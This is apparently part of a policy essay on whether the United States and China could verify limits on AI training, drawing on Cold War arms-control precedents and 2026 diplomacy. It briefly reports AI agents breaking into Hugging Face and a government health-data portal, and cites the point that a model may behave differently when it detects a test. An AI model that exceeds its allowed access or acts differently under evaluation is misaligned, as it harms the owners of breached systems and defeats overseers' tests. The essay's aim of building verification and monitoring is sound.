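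Her second example is the Russian missile that led to the end of the INF Treaty. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014, after at least a year of private meetings, but took two more years to call a meeting of the treaty's commission. It repeated the accusation every year until 2018 while Russia expanded the missile programme, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, concludes from such cases that meaningful arms control with Russia or China is impossible because their aims conflict with America's.

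Mayhew and colleagues draw a different lesson from the INF dispute. They blame much of the treaty's collapse on the parties' failure to make full use of the commission. In both accounts the commission met late, but it is hard to know whether an earlier meeting would have helped, because private talks had already failed and a state that wants a forbidden missile may keep building it.

The Krasnoyarsk case is weaker evidence for the sceptics. American intelligence found the radar during construction and the Soviet Union never finished it, so the slow response did not give Moscow a working radar.

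The test-ban dispute also doesn't fit the claim that governments overlook violations. In the same decade, the Reagan administration accused Moscow of testing above 150 kilotons on evidence that OTA found consistent with compliance. Governments may be slow to see a breach when they value an agreement and quick to see one when they dislike it. An agreement on AI would need protection against both tendencies, such as a technical body that publishes its estimates and error ranges before either government announces a finding.

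That would not make anyone act on the finding. The sceptics have a strong point here, and it is stronger for AI than for missiles. The United States left the INF Treaty five years after accusing Russia of violating it, and in that time a model trained in breach of an agreement would probably become obsolete. Dodge observes that one American administration cannot credibly commit the next to a response. A clause that automatically suspended some of the other side's obligations would not depend on a later president's decision, but it could take effect after a false alarm.

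## Would the United States and China accept verification of AI rules?

An agreement to limit large training runs would depend mainly on the United States and China. By early December 2026 they had agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had publicly offered to let the other check anything.

### What have they agreed?

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. China announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit, but the United States issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first round of the dialogue during trade talks in New York, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing carried in the Chinese financial news report *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (华尔街见闻).

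Trump and Xi then met at the White House. Erica Lonergan, writing in War on the Rocks, quotes both governments' accounts. The United States announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about SI incidents. China said that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and that AI must stay under human control.

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, while the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses "superintelligence" to mean only AI far smarter than humans. This difference could cause trouble later, because a limit on "super intelligence" would cover every model in the first sense and probably no existing model in the second.

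On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網) gave 27 November as the date of the next round. Neither government seems to have published an account of that round by early December, so it is unclear whether it took place or achieved anything.

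Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent afterwards announced an understanding about military AI, but he described it in two ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that "no major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not.

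VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the understanding that humans would control military AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Written or not, the understanding would be hard to monitor because a rival cannot see who made a decision inside a command post.

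### Confidence-building and arms control

Lonergan argues that the September agreements are *confidence-building measures* rather than arms control, since they limit neither country's AI and include no verification or enforcement. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that rivals take to be more transparent and communicate better, so that an accident or misunderstanding is less likely to become a crisis.

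The incident channel could be useful even without verification. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health-data portal. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry's systems, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. If Beijing believed it, a quick message from Washington could help prevent that misunderstanding.

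The United States and China have not said publicly who would staff their planned AI incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

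Until the United States and China adopt a more specific reporting rule, neither can prove that the other has broken the agreement. If Washington failed to report an incident, it might have hidden it, judged it too minor, or never heard of it from the company involved. A rule such as "each government will report any unauthorised access by an AI agent to a foreign government's computers within 72 hours of learning of it" would be easier to check. The targeted government could sometimes find the intrusion itself and compare dates, though it would still have to establish when the other government learned of it.

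IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a coordinating group with subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives. It borrows this format from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. The agreement's working group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). But the same article says that work on a military memorandum about preventing accidents has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves. A binding AI agreement with inspections would presumably be much harder to negotiate.

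Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official also quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He still sees value in talks that help both governments understand the risks.

### What do the two sides want?

Trump has said that the United States and China could set up safeguards together. He has also said that "whoever wins SI wins" and that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of it. Bessent wants American laboratories to keep their lead, which he calls the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

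Chinese officials speak more warmly about cooperation but attach their own conditions. A foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Foreign Minister Wang Yi asked for more dialogue on AI but opposed treating technology as a security matter, VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) reports. None of these statements includes an offer of inspections or a request for them.

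In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that cooperation should come before trust, contrary to the usual advice. The Cold War powers cooperated before they trusted each other, and Dong wants scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to start building the means of verification now. Third parties would run tests that others can repeat, and AI systems would keep tamper-evident records of their actions.

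Dong also explains why each government doubts the other's assurances. Beijing sees American safety tests as inseparable from the interests of the American companies whose models they were made for, and believes terms such as "frontier threshold" can be used to shut out a competitor. Washington puts little trust in a Chinese safety pledge that no outsider can check. Both complaints are reasonable, and repeatable tests by third parties would partly answer them, but only for the models that a country submits. Dong does not propose searching for hidden training runs, which would give the two governments the most reason to suspect each other.

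*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and European researchers, is the most direct attempt to find common ground. It draws lessons from past cooperation and considers how to turn the aims of AI policy into "concrete, checkable claims". For example, the aim "prevent the misuse of biological models" could become "the developer ran this test on the model with this fingerprint before releasing it", which an auditor can check.

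Shih and colleagues describe three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Methods already in use or development probably illustrate all three. An auditor reading a developer's records is oversight, a cryptographic demonstration that a particular program ran is proof, and taps and power meters are infrastructure. The approaches differ in how much each government would have to take on trust. Oversight depends on people with access, proof on mathematics and the machine that produces it, and infrastructure on whoever built and installed the equipment.

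The paper also discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust, but it describes the mechanisms as varying in maturity and calls for more testing. It does not represent either government's negotiating position. It is mainly evidence that researchers from both countries could agree on a text about verification.

### Whose chips would they trust?

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator pointed to calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

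Whatever the truth about the H20, the dispute shows a problem for verification. A chip that signs a report of its location could help inspectors confirm that a declared chip is where it should be. The same report could help American officials find smuggled chips and cut off the supplier, which is the purpose the Chip Security Act is meant to serve. China therefore has reason to see such features as a way to enforce export controls, even if an AI agreement later used them for something both sides wanted.

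The November rule on remote access to chips makes this worse. Washington issued it three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

The table gives a rough judgement of how each government might view devices in a Chinese data centre.

| Device | Why Beijing might distrust it | Why Washington might distrust it |
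|---|---|---|
| American AI chip that signs reports | It could contain a way to track or disable it | The operator has the chip and might extract its key |
| Chinese AI chip that signs reports | Little reason | The Chinese government could have influenced its design |
| Power meter that both sides have inspected | It could hide a transmitter | The operator could alter it after the inspection |
| Optical splitter with no electronics | It copies all the traffic to whatever is attached | Some traffic could go around it |

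Nearly all the chips in American data centres come from American designers, so Beijing would have to rely on reports from American chips to check on American companies. Washington can still learn something from Nvidia's chips in China, but that is becoming harder. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can license is the H200, and Bessent says they have ordered few because China is building its own supply. Export controls that push China towards its own chips also reduce the number of chips in China whose reports Washington might believe.

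Both sides would therefore probably prefer simple devices that they can take apart. Suppose China supplies 20 power meters, and American inspectors dismantle ten chosen at random and install the other ten. If China had altered five of the 20, the inspectors would have about a 98% chance of dismantling at least one of them. If it had altered only one, the chance would be 50%. The method also works only if inspectors can see an alteration, which they might not be able to do in a processor.

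### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Most precedents for verification between rivals involve nuclear weapons. Panda recently co-wrote a *Foreign Affairs* essay with Chris LaRoche on the trouble with comparing AI to nuclear weapons, but still considers verification one area where the comparison helps. There are at least four reasons to doubt that the comparison holds for the United States and China.

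The United States and the Soviet Union limited missiles when their forces were roughly equal. Neither Washington nor Beijing accepts equality as its goal in AI. The United States wants to stay ahead, and McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If the United States had five times as many AI chips as China, Beijing would resent a freeze because it would preserve the gap, while an equal cap would make the United States give up its lead. China already makes a similar objection to nuclear limits. A 2026 article in the state newspaper Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, calls three-way nuclear negotiations unfair and unrealistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

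Governments owned the missiles they limited, whereas private companies build most advanced AI models. A government therefore needs a law or a contract to open a data centre to inspectors, when it could simply order its army to open a silo. Inspectors have dealt with the private owners of chemical plants for decades, so states know how to overcome this obstacle.

AI models also change much faster than missiles. A silo stays the same for years, but Dong notes that developers update models rapidly and that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Dong concludes that verification has to be continuous, since a certificate would soon be out of date. Monitoring chips instead of models would help, because operators replace hardware less often than they update software.

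Daley raises the most serious difference from the Cold War, which is that a lasting lead in AI would leave the winner no reason to accept monitoring. In the Cold War, a few extra missiles could not give either side a safe victory. But a government that refused limits on AI for this reason would have to be confident that it would win and that the system it built would remain under its control. A government less sure of either would have more reason to want limits on its rival, and would have to accept limits itself to get them.

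One reply is that arms-control methods can transfer to AI even if the strategy does not. amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, argues that verification technology made nuclear cooperation possible and could let both countries slow AI development without trusting each other. Random sampling, serial numbers and managed access work in much the same way whatever the inspectors are checking, but seismic monitoring does not transfer because a training run sends out no comparable signal.

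However, a verification method is useful only once governments want the agreement it serves. Panda and McKeon observe that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, though technology also limited it. Better devices can make an agreement safer for two undecided governments, but they are unlikely to persuade a government that thinks it will win.

### Two decades of preparation for a test ban

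Scientists sometimes worked on verification long before governments wanted a treaty. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, which included seismologists from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries. Their task was to design a worldwide system for exchanging earthquake and explosion data, without judging whether a complete test ban was desirable.

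The group tested its ideas in three large trials. In 1984, stations in dozens of countries exchanged brief measurements, such as a tremor's arrival time and strength. In 1991, they also exchanged the recorded waveforms. From 1995, the group ran a prototype of a permanent monitoring system. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, twenty years after the group began, and its monitoring network built on this work. The treaty has not entered into force, but the network operates and has detected North Korea's nuclear tests.

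The two countries' scientists could do similar work on AI while their governments are only talking. Panda and McKeon advise preparing the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and they propose an exchange of verification experts. They also want specialists in nuclear weapons and in AI to talk to each other more, because a good technical design still has to be turned into a diplomatic text and a lasting institution.

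The seismologists had some advantages. Their instruments also served earthquake research, so countries had a reason to run them even without a treaty, and a record of ground movement reveals few secrets. A network tap has fewer peaceful uses and could expose a company's model. The physics of earthquakes also did not change in those twenty years, but a method designed for today's chips may not work on the next generation.

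AI researchers can make their own test cases, which is a large advantage. Seismologists had to wait for earthquakes and explosions, but anyone with a small cluster can hide a training run on it at any time.

### What could be tested sooner?

The incident channel would be the easiest part to test. Each government could send the other a practice alert at an unannounced time and record how long the alert took to reach someone who understood it. The test would require no access to any model and would quickly show whether the channel had competent staff.

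Institutes in both countries could extend Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods by running the same evaluation on the same *open-weight* model, one whose developer has published its weights. If their scores differed, they could look for the cause without exposing anyone's secrets. The result would show whether Dong's idea of repeatable tests works across the two countries before anyone applied it to a private model. The institutes should avoid evaluations that would teach either side how to make a weapon.

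A harder trial would use a small data centre in a third country. One team would run ordinary work and sometimes hide a forbidden training run in it. A second team would try to find the hidden runs using taps, power meters and by rerunning computations. At two hidden runs a week, 59 would take about seven months. If the second team found all 59, it could say with 95% confidence that it would catch at least 95% of runs of that kind. Measuring false alarms would require a similar number of cases with no hidden run.

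The cluster could use H200s, but it should also include Chinese chips, because the two designs may round numbers differently. If an Nvidia chip can't reproduce a Chinese chip's training run closely enough, each country's trusted cluster might need the other's hardware. Testing both in a trial could reveal this problem before a dispute.

Such a trial would also teach both governments which ways of cheating work. Each could test the most sensitive attacks on its own, but then neither would know how much the other had held back. A team with seven months and a few hundred chips is also a weaker opponent than a government with years to prepare, so a system that withstood the team might still fail against a government.

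According to amodo, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing automated AI development. Most of these trials would require far less from the US and Chinese governments than a treaty would, mainly permission for their scientists to take part and export licences for the equipment. If the two governments refused even that, it would be strong evidence that they are not ready to accept verification of a binding rule.
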